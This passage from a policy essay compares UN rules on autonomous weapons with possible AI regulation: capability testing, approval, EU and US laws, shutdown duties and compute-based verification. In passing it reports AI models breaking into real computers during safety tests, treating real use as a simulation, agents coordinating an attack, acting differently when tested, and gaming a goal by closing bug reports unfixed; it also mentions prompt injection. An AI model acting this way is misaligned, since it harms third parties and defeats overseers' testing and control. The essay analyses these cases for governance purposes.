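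Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took such actions in 31% and 33% of runs. With 150 runs, sampling error alone is about seven percentage points either way, so the results can distinguish both models from Mythos 5 but not from each other. The rates are probably higher than in ordinary use because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake in its written reasoning. That was correct in the exercise, but in the original incident Mythos 5 had described the real internet as a simulation.

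Test results are hard to interpret when a model confuses tests with real use. They are too favourable if the model behaves well only when it notices a test. They may be too harsh if it behaves recklessly because it takes everything for a simulation, unless it makes the same mistake in real use, as Mythos 5 apparently did.

Anthropic's tests before release had not predicted behaviour this serious. They included no cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of both simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added one but expects that other gaps in its tests remain. Other developers have had similar trouble. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test.

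### Changes in capability after approval

Even a perfect test measures a system only as it was on the day of the test. An army usually knows when it has modified a drone, so the UN draft could call for a new review after significant changes. An AI agent can change more often, and its developer may not know that it has changed.

A customer can give the agent new tools, as when the insurer from the earlier example connects its claims agents to its bank. Twenty optional tools allow more than a million combinations, too many to run 30,000 trials on each. Customers can also let a model use more computation on each answer, which improves its capability without further training, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

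Further training can change behaviour in ways that are barely visible in tests. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that rewarded it for stopping at legitimate obstacles, and another without those exercises and with a penalty for unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the decline was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees also found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual recklessness. This happened before release, but a routine update to an approved model could have the same effect and look just as harmless.

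Agents can also act together in ways that tests of a single agent would miss. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to stay isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them took part in an attack.

Approval therefore has to apply to a particular configuration of model, tools, computation and number of copies. A developer could test the model with more tools than any customer will receive and obtain approval for everything up to that limit. This would avoid a new test for every small change, although extra tools do not always make a model more dangerous in a predictable way.

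### A threshold, a presumption or regular retesting

With a fixed threshold, everyone knows the rule in advance. It works well for faults that are common enough to count. Kaur calculates that 299 trials without a fault support a 1% limit on the fault rate, and the widely used safety benchmark AdvBench already has 520 prompts. A threshold works badly for rare disasters and for any measure that becomes unreliable near the limit, as time horizons do. Developers would also train their models to do well on whichever test the law named. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI companies' own safety frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk, unlike rules in aviation and nuclear power.

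Tests can show that a system has an ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one, so the choice of who bears the burden of proof could decide most of the difficult cases. If the regulator has to prove that a system is dangerous, a system that nobody has tested properly stays legal. A presumption of danger would instead require the developer to prove that its system is safe. Present methods may not make this possible for any strong general agent, in which case the presumption would ban all of them.

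Some companies already apply a milder version to themselves. In 2025 several developers announced that they could not rule out that new models had crossed a danger threshold, and they added safeguards as a precaution. A drafter could similarly impose stricter conditions, instead of prohibition, when the presumption is not rebutted. That seems sensible for harms that people can repair. The case for prohibition despite weak evidence is stronger for an engineered pandemic, where the first failure could cause irreparable harm.

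Regular retesting deals with drift. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls for iterative evaluation as the capabilities of autonomous systems grow. Testing only on fixed dates suits AI poorly, because a developer may update a model a week after its annual test. A change of model, tools or scale should therefore also trigger a new test. This would be slow and expensive. METR usually needs one or two weeks for about 1,000 runs, a thirtieth of the 30,000 runs needed here. Testers would also need new tasks, since old ones can end up in training data.

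Records of actual use can supply far more evidence. An agent that does a million tasks a day completes 30,000 in about 43 minutes, under real conditions. METR (2026) relied partly on such evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe. It would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. But the public suffers the harm from any failures during such use, and somebody has to notice them. A small initial release would limit the damage, except where even one failure would be unacceptably severe.

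These options work best together. An easily measured property, such as training compute or access to payments, could trigger the presumption. The developer or the business that deploys the agent would then rebut the presumption for a stated job and configuration, and the approval would lapse when either changed. The insurer's claims team could probably pass. Its task is narrow, its environment consists of claims files and a payment system, and the insurer has years of old claims with known outcomes to replay. The unattended coding agent would find it much harder to pass, because its task and environment lack such limits.

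## Writing the duties for permitted systems

A strong agent that falls outside the ban, or whose danger nobody managed to measure, ends up in the regulation tier, and its safety depends on the conditions there. The UN conditions are a reasonable first draft for agents because autonomous weapons and AI agents, once started, both make choices that nobody reviews one by one.

### Translating the UN conditions

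The table takes its conditions from the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS, which is fuller than the adopted text.

| UN condition | Counterpart for a general agent | Does the safeguard still do its job? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | Limits on permissions, running time, spending and number of copies | Mostly, for losses that pass through accounts the owner controls. Other effects can spread much further than the permission suggests. |
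| No significant change to mission parameters without a human | No change to the agent's goals, instructions or code without an authorised person | Partly. Software can lock the instructions, but the agent still interprets them. |
| Timely deactivation and/or self-deactivation | Shutdown of every copy, and passwords that expire | Yes on a company's own servers, no for published weights. |
| Legal review before use and after significant changes | Assessment before release and after significant changes | Weakly. The assessor has no settled body of law to apply and no fixed list of uses. |
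| Training for commanders and operators | Instructions and training for businesses and users | Weakly. An army can order soldiers to take a course, but a developer cannot order its customers to. |
| Responsible chain of command | Named responsible person at each company involved | Partly. Somebody answers for the agent but may be unable to stop it. |
| Internal investigation of incidents | Investigation, with reports to a regulator | Yes, and perhaps better, because one correction can reach every copy the developer hosts. |

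The limits on scale carry over best, because they cap the damage without anyone having to predict what the machine will do. But they have to cap the total. Suppose 50 of the insurer's 200 claims agents send payments, each can make 20 payments an hour, and an employee must approve anything above $10,000. If a fraudster discovers wording that makes the agents accept any claim, the insurer can lose up to

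50 × 20 × $10,000 = $10 million an hour.

Over a ten-hour night that comes to $100 million, even though every payment is within the limit. A daily ceiling of $500,000, enforced by the bank's software, would stop the losses after three minutes. The UN draft's limit on the number of engagements restricts the total damage a drone can do in the same way.

An agent's spending is easy to cap because amounts of money can be added together. Other permissions are harder to limit. A drone that stays within two square kilometres cannot hit the next town, but an agent that may only send email can persuade somebody in another country to act for it. A coding agent allowed to publish software updates can affect every computer that installs them.

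The rule against changing the mission is also harder to apply to AI agents. A drone's mission consists of a target profile, an area and a time, and its software can lock all three. An agent's mission is often a sentence. If a manager tells a coding agent to reduce the number of open bug reports, the agent can close the reports without fixing the bugs, even if its instructions are locked. The rule works better against literal self-modification, since a company can deny an agent permission to edit its own instructions, settings or weights.

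A drafter should also specify which human may change the mission. Attackers hide instructions in web pages and emails that agents read, which is called prompt injection. If the rule required only "human intervention", an attacker's hidden instructions would satisfy it.

Shutting down an agent can itself do damage. A torpedo that disarms itself leaves nothing running, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave it unusable, and any orders the agent has placed will still arrive. The duty should therefore require the agent to stop at a safe point when there is time to reach one. Passwords that expire after an hour unless a person renews them are a good counterpart to self-deactivation. A copy of the agent on an unknown computer would keep running, but it would lose access to its owner's accounts.

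Of the duties for permitted weapons, legal review transfers least well to AI. A weapons reviewer asks whether international law would prohibit using the weapon in some or all circumstances. Someone assessing a general agent can collect plenty of evidence but has no comparable question to answer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, draws on model evaluations, outside research, consultation with experts and monitoring after release, which are sensible sources but don't settle how much risk is too much. In the United States, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday, a 2026 executive order lets the federal government vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release. Developers can opt out, whereas parties to Additional Protocol I have a legal duty to review their weapons.

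### Bans and duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the most developed law that combines bans with duties. It sorts AI systems by the risk of their use and has separate rules for general-purpose models. An amending law of 8 July 2026 added two bans and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives these dates.

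| Rules | Date they apply from |
|---|---|
| The original eight bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Two further bans | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

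The original bans mostly concern what people do with AI. They include social scoring, inferring employees' or pupils' emotions, and live facial recognition by police in public places, some with exceptions. A company may build a model that can read emotions from faces, but it breaks the law if it sells or uses the model for a banned purpose, such as monitoring office staff.

The new bans cover realistic sexual images of identifiable people made without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law, says the prohibition "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images. Selling a system is illegal if its maker intends it to produce the banned material. It is also illegal if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant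 technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards. An image generator with no filters may therefore be illegal to sell, but adding good filters makes it legal. A user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the material.

This clause is probably the Act's most useful model for general agents, because failing a duty puts the system in the prohibition tier. A similar rule could ban the sale of an agent if breaking into other people's computers is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the developer has not installed adequate safeguards. An agent could keep the ability to find security flaws, which engineers need to repair software, as long as its developer prevented abuse of that ability.

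The hard part is deciding which safeguards are adequate. Under the amending law, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the outcome or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Without the second condition, poor safeguards would pass whenever the whole industry's were poor. But how much reduction is sufficient still depends on the danger, and a filter that stops 99% of attempts might be enough for one but not for another.

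High-risk systems come with a longer list of duties. Their developers must manage risks, check the training data, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Businesses that use the systems must follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee them.

Because the law lists high-risk uses, it can miss similar ones. The list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but leaves out handling private insurance claims, so the insurer's agents could wrongly refuse thousands of claims without counting as high-risk. The unattended coding agent would usually fall outside the list too, no matter how capable its model is.

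The Act deals with capability through its duties for general-purpose models. All developers of these models must document them, inform the businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them against deliberate attacks, assess and reduce the wider risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Developers of very capable models therefore have more duties, but the Act sets no level of capability at which a model becomes illegal.

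High-risk duties also depend on technical standards that turn a phrase like "human oversight" into requirements an engineer can check. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management. Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendment was mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time.

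The amending law also weakened a duty in much the same way as the chair's September edit in Geneva did. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level of it. Both changes relieve people of promising something they cannot fully deliver, but they also make it easier to comply with minimal training, such as a slide show.

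### South Korea and the American states

South Korea's framework act, in force since 22 January 2026, combines support for the AI industry with safety duties. Companies that provide "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, energy and loan decisions, must manage risks, protect users and arrange human oversight. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life. The act has no list of banned practices. Its largest administrative fine is 30 million won, around $20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines. Under the amended European law, the top fine for breaking a ban is €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to an independent guide also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

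The three American state laws concentrate on the developers of the most powerful models.

| Law | In force | Main duties for large frontier developers | Bans a class of model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
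| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | No |

The California and New York details come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the Illinois audit details come from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

New York came closest to a ban. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the bill close to California's law. The prohibition would have left a court to decide which risks were unreasonable, with little to guide it. Without it, New York, like California, relied on companies to decide when a model was too dangerous to release.

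California's law does give those decisions some legal force. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes. If a company promises not to release a model above some danger threshold without certain safeguards, it can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking that promise. The company has in effect written its own conditional ban, which it can change if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

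### Who carries each duty

The December draft keeps responsibility with people and tells states to ensure individual accountability, including through a chain of human command. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) supported the principle but argued that people can be meaningfully responsible only if they have meaningful control.

That objection also applies to the counterpart in the table, a named responsible person. Suppose a coding agent deletes a company's live customer database. The developer trained the agent to finish tasks and rarely ask questions. A second company hosted it. The software company that bought it gave it the database password, and an employee there told it to clear out old records. If the law made the employee responsible, it would punish the person who knew least about the agent and had the least power over it.

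An army has a hierarchy for this, in which a commander can order a subordinate to stop and each officer answers to another. The companies behind an agent have contracts with each other, but none can give the others orders. The comparison works better inside a single company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an advisory group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee provides oversight. That structure doesn't cover the customer who gives the agent a password.

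OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, inference providers (the companies that host and run models), deployers and users to secure the systems they control. The principle is sound, although OpenAI, as a developer, has an interest in sharing the burden. Only the developer can test the model thoroughly before release. The inference provider can stop every copy it runs. The deployer knows what the agent is connected to, so it should set the permissions and the spending limit, and appoint someone with the authority and the technical means to stop the agent. The user can be responsible for little beyond deliberate misuse.

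Armies also have bargaining power. A note from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute for an event that UNODA listed describes procurement as the phase in which armies specify how people will interact with a weapon and carry out legal reviews. An army can refuse to buy a drone until the manufacturer adds a timer, whereas a florist who wants an AI agent has to accept the company's standard terms or do without. A law on agents therefore has to impose on developers some of the requirements that an army would write into its contract.

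The AI Act lets responsibility move between companies. A business that changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk, for example by using a chatbot to rank job applicants, becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. Under the 2026 amendment, the original developer must then give that business documentation, a description of known limitations and failures, and technical access for tests.

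But the original developer does not have to provide this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer of general agents could put that prohibition in its standard terms and leave customers to assess a model they cannot inspect. It would still have separate duties for general-purpose models, including informing businesses that build on them. For agents, a better rule would require the developer either to help or to prevent the prohibited use by technical means.

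An international agreement would reach these companies through national law. It could adapt the UN draft's clause requiring states to take appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations committed by people or on territory under their jurisdiction. The AI Act extends further, binding providers that sell in the Union wherever they are established, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

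### What companies have promised

Companies have imposed some of the most specific duties on themselves. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, describes safeguards for research, for use by the company's own staff and for release to customers. They include *Control Room*, a central system that tracks the models running on OpenAI's research infrastructure. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also stops the models if Control Room itself fails, much as a munition can be designed to disarm itself after losing contact.

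With a switch like this, the insurer's claims agents could make only about ten more payments after the decision to stop them, worth at most $100,000. But the 35 seconds start with that decision, so if nobody notices the fraud until morning, the loss is still $100 million. A duty to shut down an agent therefore does little without a duty to monitor it. Control Room also covers research work, and agents that customers run would need a switch of their own.

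OpenAI has made a similar start on safety cases. In September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complications that make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. By November it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, or from there to release.

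Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal controls, audits and scrutiny by company boards. The accord is voluntary, though the White House is considering making it binding. Zachary Basu of Axios summed up part of its message as "police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

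*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The auditors will therefore be in place before the standards are due. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against rules the company did not write. If AI companies write their own standards, an auditor can confirm that a company kept its promises but may have no basis for objecting that they were too weak.

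### Making up for a narrow ban, or legitimising what it leaves out

A good regulation tier can protect people even when the ban is too narrow. The insurer's daily ceiling works without anyone having to decide beforehand which systems are dangerous. It protects people whether the agents make a mistake, fall for a fraud or turn out to be more capable than anyone had measured.

Duties to report incidents can also lead to a wider ban. The European list grew from eight bans to ten after "nudification" apps had spread widely, a problem anyone could see. Regulators would need incident reports to learn about less visible problems, such as agents that keep exceeding their permissions inside companies.

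A duty can work as a temporary ban. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan that would bar developers from going past each agreed capability threshold until they had shown adequate safeguards. The proposal leaves open where the thresholds should be and how a developer would pass, so it could be a serious barrier or a formality.

A spending ceiling does not stop an agent from giving someone instructions for making a pathogen, and an incident report filed after a pandemic starts comes too late to prevent it. For harms like these, regulation can make up for a missing ban only if its conditions are strict enough to have the same effect.

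Critics fear that setting conditions for a system will make it respectable when it should be illegal. For example, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools, Astra could find unknown security holes and work out how to attack many well-defended systems through them, with little human direction. A capability limit on hacking would target this kind of system, but under OpenAI's framework, reaching the threshold led to stronger safeguards. Someone who wanted the ability banned would see a company approving its own product. OpenAI can answer that the same ability helps defenders repair their software and that the safeguards reduce the risk.

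A similar problem arises when duties take effect after systems are already on sale. The European Union postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems but kept allowing their sale. A company can therefore sell hiring software in 2026 without meeting those duties. Software on sale before December 2027 can generally avoid them afterwards too, unless its design changes significantly.

Conditions can legitimise a system or make it safer, depending largely on what would have happened without them. Few governments want to ban coding agents, so sensible duties for these systems are probably a gain. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone has good reason to reject a licence for building it, whatever the conditions. Stop Killer Robots asks for both prohibitions and positive obligations on autonomous weapons, which makes sense if the obligations do not replace the bans it wants.

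A drafter can reduce the danger by stating that compliance is neither a finding of safety nor a defence against liability. The law could also make permission lapse if the standards are not ready by a fixed date. In Europe, such a clause would have shut down hiring software in August 2026 because standards committees had missed their deadlines. That would have been hard on companies that had done nothing wrong, but it would also have given them a strong reason to help the committees finish.

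## Deciding whether the rules bind development or only use

Most legal duties for AI companies begin when they sell a system, and most rules for armies begin when they use a weapon. A drafter could also bind people earlier, while they are training a model or building a weapon. Negotiators at the UN considered some such rules and then dropped most of them.

### What the weapons text lost

In the December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS told states to "refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" LAWS that no army could use lawfully. States could keep such weapons only for training and for developing countermeasures, in the minimum quantity necessary, and had to destroy them afterwards. An army expecting attacks by an enemy's illegal drones could keep a few such drones to practise on. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions has a similar exception. According to a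 United Nations transcript, Australia accepted the paragraph on the basis that a future negotiation would settle how it worked, including the exceptions for countermeasures.

On 3 September 2026 Robert in den Bosch deleted it because he found neither "shall" nor "should" workable. He could have tried "must", which the text uses elsewhere. But Türkiye, at least, accepted "must" only as a description of existing obligations, and the delegations would probably not all have agreed that a duty not to manufacture already existed. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal to use, but it does not expressly forbid building one that fails the review.

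According to the United Nations transcript, Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion, but none of them rejected the text because of it. Brazil's delegate expected future work to solve the problem. Armenia's delegate had wanted the text to address transfers, including the risk that weapons end up with someone other than the intended buyer. In den Bosch also said that the paragraph might return in negotiations on an instrument. Those negotiations now look distant. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked the November conference from giving a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and that talks will continue until 2028.

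IANS reported that Human Rights Watch found a second loss in the final text, which no longer refers to the design and development of autonomous weapons. The December draft had two general statements on the subject. One affirmed that humanitarian law applies fully to the development of LAWS as well as their use. The other required people to take the prohibitions and measures into account in design, development and use.

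In den Bosch's summary of the adopted report, recorded in the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting, is consistent with both deletions. It mentions no limit on manufacture or transfer, but it includes measures to reduce risk "at various stages of the life cycle", and the legal reviews also remain. So the text still includes some steps for armies to take before they deploy a weapon, but no general instruction to build weapons with the prohibitions in mind. According to the United Nations, Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research, development and industrial activities, or require anyone to share source code or training data.

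Deleting the paragraph was probably a small practical loss for weapons, because it covered only LAWS that are unlawful everywhere, and few armies would want one. The deletion would have mattered more if the ban had been wider. The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people would also cover development, whereas a ban on their use alone would depend on the restraint of whoever acquired them.

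### What older treaties ban

SIPRI's *Towards multilateral policy on autonomous weapon systems* (2025) lists treaties whose titles show the difference between banning a weapon's use and banning the weapon itself. The CCW's full title refers to restrictions on "the use" of certain weapons, while the title of the 1997 mine treaty also mentions stockpiling, production and transfer.

The CCW's title mentions only the use of weapons, but its protocol on blinding lasers also covers transfer. It bans the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. For other military lasers, such as rangefinders, armies must take feasible precautions against blinding anyone. The protocol therefore has two tiers of its own, but neither prohibits a state from building or stockpiling blinding lasers.

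| Agreement | Use | Development | Production and stockpiling | Transfer | International inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Banned, as the parties later confirmed | Banned | Banned | Banned | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned | Yes |
| CCW protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | Banned | Allowed | Allowed | Banned | No |
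| LAWS text, December 2025 draft (non-binding) | Unlawful uses and types prohibited | Prohibitions "taken into account" | States refrain, for unlawful types | States refrain, for unlawful types | No |
| LAWS text as adopted (non-binding) | Unlawful uses and types prohibited | No prohibition | No prohibition | No prohibition | No |

A ban on use has been enough for blinding lasers so far, perhaps because armies never wanted them very much. A similar ban did not stop states from stockpiling chemical weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their manufacture. Many states reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so they had a reason to keep stockpiles in case an enemy broke the rule. When the Chemical Weapons Convention later required states to declare their stockpiles, Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly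 28,000.

The biological convention shows that a ban on development can fail as well. The Soviet Union helped launch the treaty and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and the treaty gave nobody the power to inspect the plant.

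### Harm before anyone uses the product

The Sverdlovsk leak is a closer analogy for advanced AI than a drone that sits in a depot until somebody launches it, because the spores killed people without anyone deciding to use them. An AI agent can also do damage while its developer is still working on it. Claude models broke into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests in 2026 without any customer asking them to, so a rule limited to use by customers would not have covered those incidents.

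Developers also use models internally before releasing them, often to write code and do AI research. Laws that apply only from the point of sale can miss this stage. The EU's AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before release, apart from tests in real-world conditions. As a partial exception, developers of the largest models must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's computing threshold. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Neither law prohibits a company from using a dangerous model internally.

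Release is the next point at which a developer can lose control of a model. If a company sells access to a model on its own servers, it can withdraw the model after discovering a dangerous ability. If it publishes the weights, thousands of people may have copied them by the next day, and some will train away the safeguards. Theft of the weights has the same result. A ban on using the model to attack computers would still apply to these people, but the police would have to find them one at a time. A ban on building or publishing the model would be easier to enforce because it applies to a developer whose identity is already known.

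However, a ban on developing a capability would require developers to obey a rule before they can test whether they are breaking it. The ban could also stop useful work. For example, a security company may need an agent that attacks networks in order to learn how to defend them. The December draft's exception for countermeasures would allow this, but its limits depend on physical quantities, and "the minimum quantity necessary" means very little for a file, though it is easy to understand for drones. The duty to destroy leftovers is also hard to verify, because an inspector who watches an engineer delete the file cannot know whether there is another copy.

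A rule could reduce the first problem by requiring tests during training. Suppose a developer had to pause and test the model at 10^25 operations and again each time the total computation doubled. By 10^27 operations, the developer would have run seven or eight tests. If any test showed a prohibited ability, training would end. The tests would miss an ability that testers failed to bring out, but the developer would not have to predict before training began what the finished model could do.

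### Banning by purpose, with a graded list

The Chemical Weapons Convention had to cover chemicals with both peaceful and military uses. Phosgene killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. Banning phosgene would have closed those factories. The drafters instead wrote the general purpose criterion, under which a toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons.

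Thiodiglycol shows how the two parts work together. Manufacturers use it in inks and dyes, but a chemist can turn it into mustard gas in one step. An ink factory with several tonnes and plenty of orders passes the test. Someone with the same amount and no customers probably fails, whatever they say about their intentions, because the quantity doesn't fit the stated purpose.

The criterion also covers chemicals that the drafters had never heard of. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on the convention's lists. It still counted as a chemical weapon because of its purpose. The parties agreed to add Novichok agents to the lists in late 2019.

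The UN defines LAWS by capability, not purpose. That is sensible for a weapon, since an army could describe almost any drone as mainly for surveillance. For general AI, a purpose test is attractive because the same model can help a drug company avoid toxic molecules and help a terrorist find them. The law could treat these uses differently without making the ability itself illegal.

But the developer of a general model can honestly say that its purpose is to be useful for almost anything, so every commercial model would pass the first half of the criterion. The second half might still constrain some developers. A company that says it is building an agent to answer customer complaints has no need to train it on methods for making viruses more contagious, and a regulator could ask why the company had included them.

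The larger problem is that many supporters of a capability limit worry about accidents. They think a company with good intentions could build a system it cannot control. A purpose test would not stop such a company, because its purpose is peaceful. The test is therefore much better suited to limiting misuse than to banning superintelligence.

The convention's lists, or schedules, may be easier to borrow. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few peaceful uses, such as sarin, and a state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 contains risky chemicals with some commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical a year must declare it, and inspectors can visit a site whose plants together declare more than 200 tonnes.

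An AI treaty could use similar schedules. Models that can guide a novice through making a pandemic virus might be legal only in a few inspected laboratories. Models that can break into well-defended networks might require a licence and a record of every customer. Ordinary general agents might need to be declared only above a certain scale. Governments could move an ability from one schedule to another without rewriting the treaty. The LAWS text has no such mechanism. It sorts systems by whether their use is lawful and doesn't grade the permitted ones by danger.

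The weak point of an AI schedule is identifying which models belong on it. A chemist with the right instrument can tell sarin from fertiliser, but inspectors would have to classify an AI model by testing it, and tests can seldom rule out an ability. Quantity is also less informative than it is for chemicals, because anyone with one copy of a model can run ten thousand by renting enough computers. An AI schedule would therefore need the purpose test behind it, as the chemical lists do, to cover anything the schedule missed.

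### Checking that nobody is breaking the rule

The CCW offers little help with checking compliance. In 2006 its parties agreed to consult one another about problems, exchange reports and keep a pool of experts states could ask for advice, but the convention has no inspectors. The December draft on LAWS likewise left each state to suppress violations under its jurisdiction and investigate its own incidents. Even inspectors would struggle with some of the rules, since a software setting may determine whether a drone waits for an operator's approval before attacking.

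The biological convention still has no inspectorate either. Its parties have been drafting decisions on two proposed mechanisms, according to CBW Events, which follows the convention's meetings, and transfer controls have been among their most difficult subjects for years. The chemical convention has the strongest verification system of these treaties. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, receives declarations, visits plants and can inspect at short notice if one party accuses another. No party has ever requested one of these challenge inspections, so verification has relied mostly on routine visits.

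A limit on AI development would need something to declare and inspect, and computing power is the usual candidate. An inspector can estimate the operations in a training run as

C = n × s × u × t,

where n is the number of chips, s is the operations each chip can do per second, u is the share of that speed the run achieves, and t is the time in seconds. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 10^15 operations per second. If a run achieves 40% of that speed for 30 days, each chip contributes about 10^21 operations. The table assumes that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling.

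| Training run | H100 chips needed for 30 days | Electrical power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | about 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts |
| 10^25 | about 10,000 | 14 megawatts |
| 10^26 | about 100,000 | 140 megawatts |
| 10^27 | about 1,000,000 | 1,400 megawatts |

A run at the bottom of the table would fit in an ordinary commercial building and use too little electricity to attract attention. The run at the top would need more power than a typical nuclear reactor produces. Runs on newer chips need less of everything, but the ratio between the rows stays the same. Smaller runs are harder to detect, so a lower limit requires more intrusive checking.

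Two of the main proposals from 2025 would cap the computation used in training, but at very different levels. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would set the cap at 10^27 operations and require licences for the riskier systems below that. Governments could find most violations by watching a small number of enormous data centres. MIRI researchers proposed a much lower limit of 10^24, which they would enforce by tracking AI chips and requiring any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of full speed would take about five years to reach the limit, so a single cluster that small could not break the ban in any useful time.

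Someone could try to connect many small clusters over the internet. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on computers spread across three continents. Training it on a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^22 operations by the usual formula, a seventeenth of the MIRI limit. The method is worth watching, though this project was still a long way from training a frontier model in secret.

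A fixed limit also weakens as researchers find better ways to train models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a training run at the legal limit would reach a level of performance that used to take eight times as much computation. MIRI's researchers therefore propose restricting some AI research too. This follows from their view of the danger, but it is the hardest part of their proposal to accept or enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but they would struggle to detect a better training method that someone works out at home in a few pages of mathematics.

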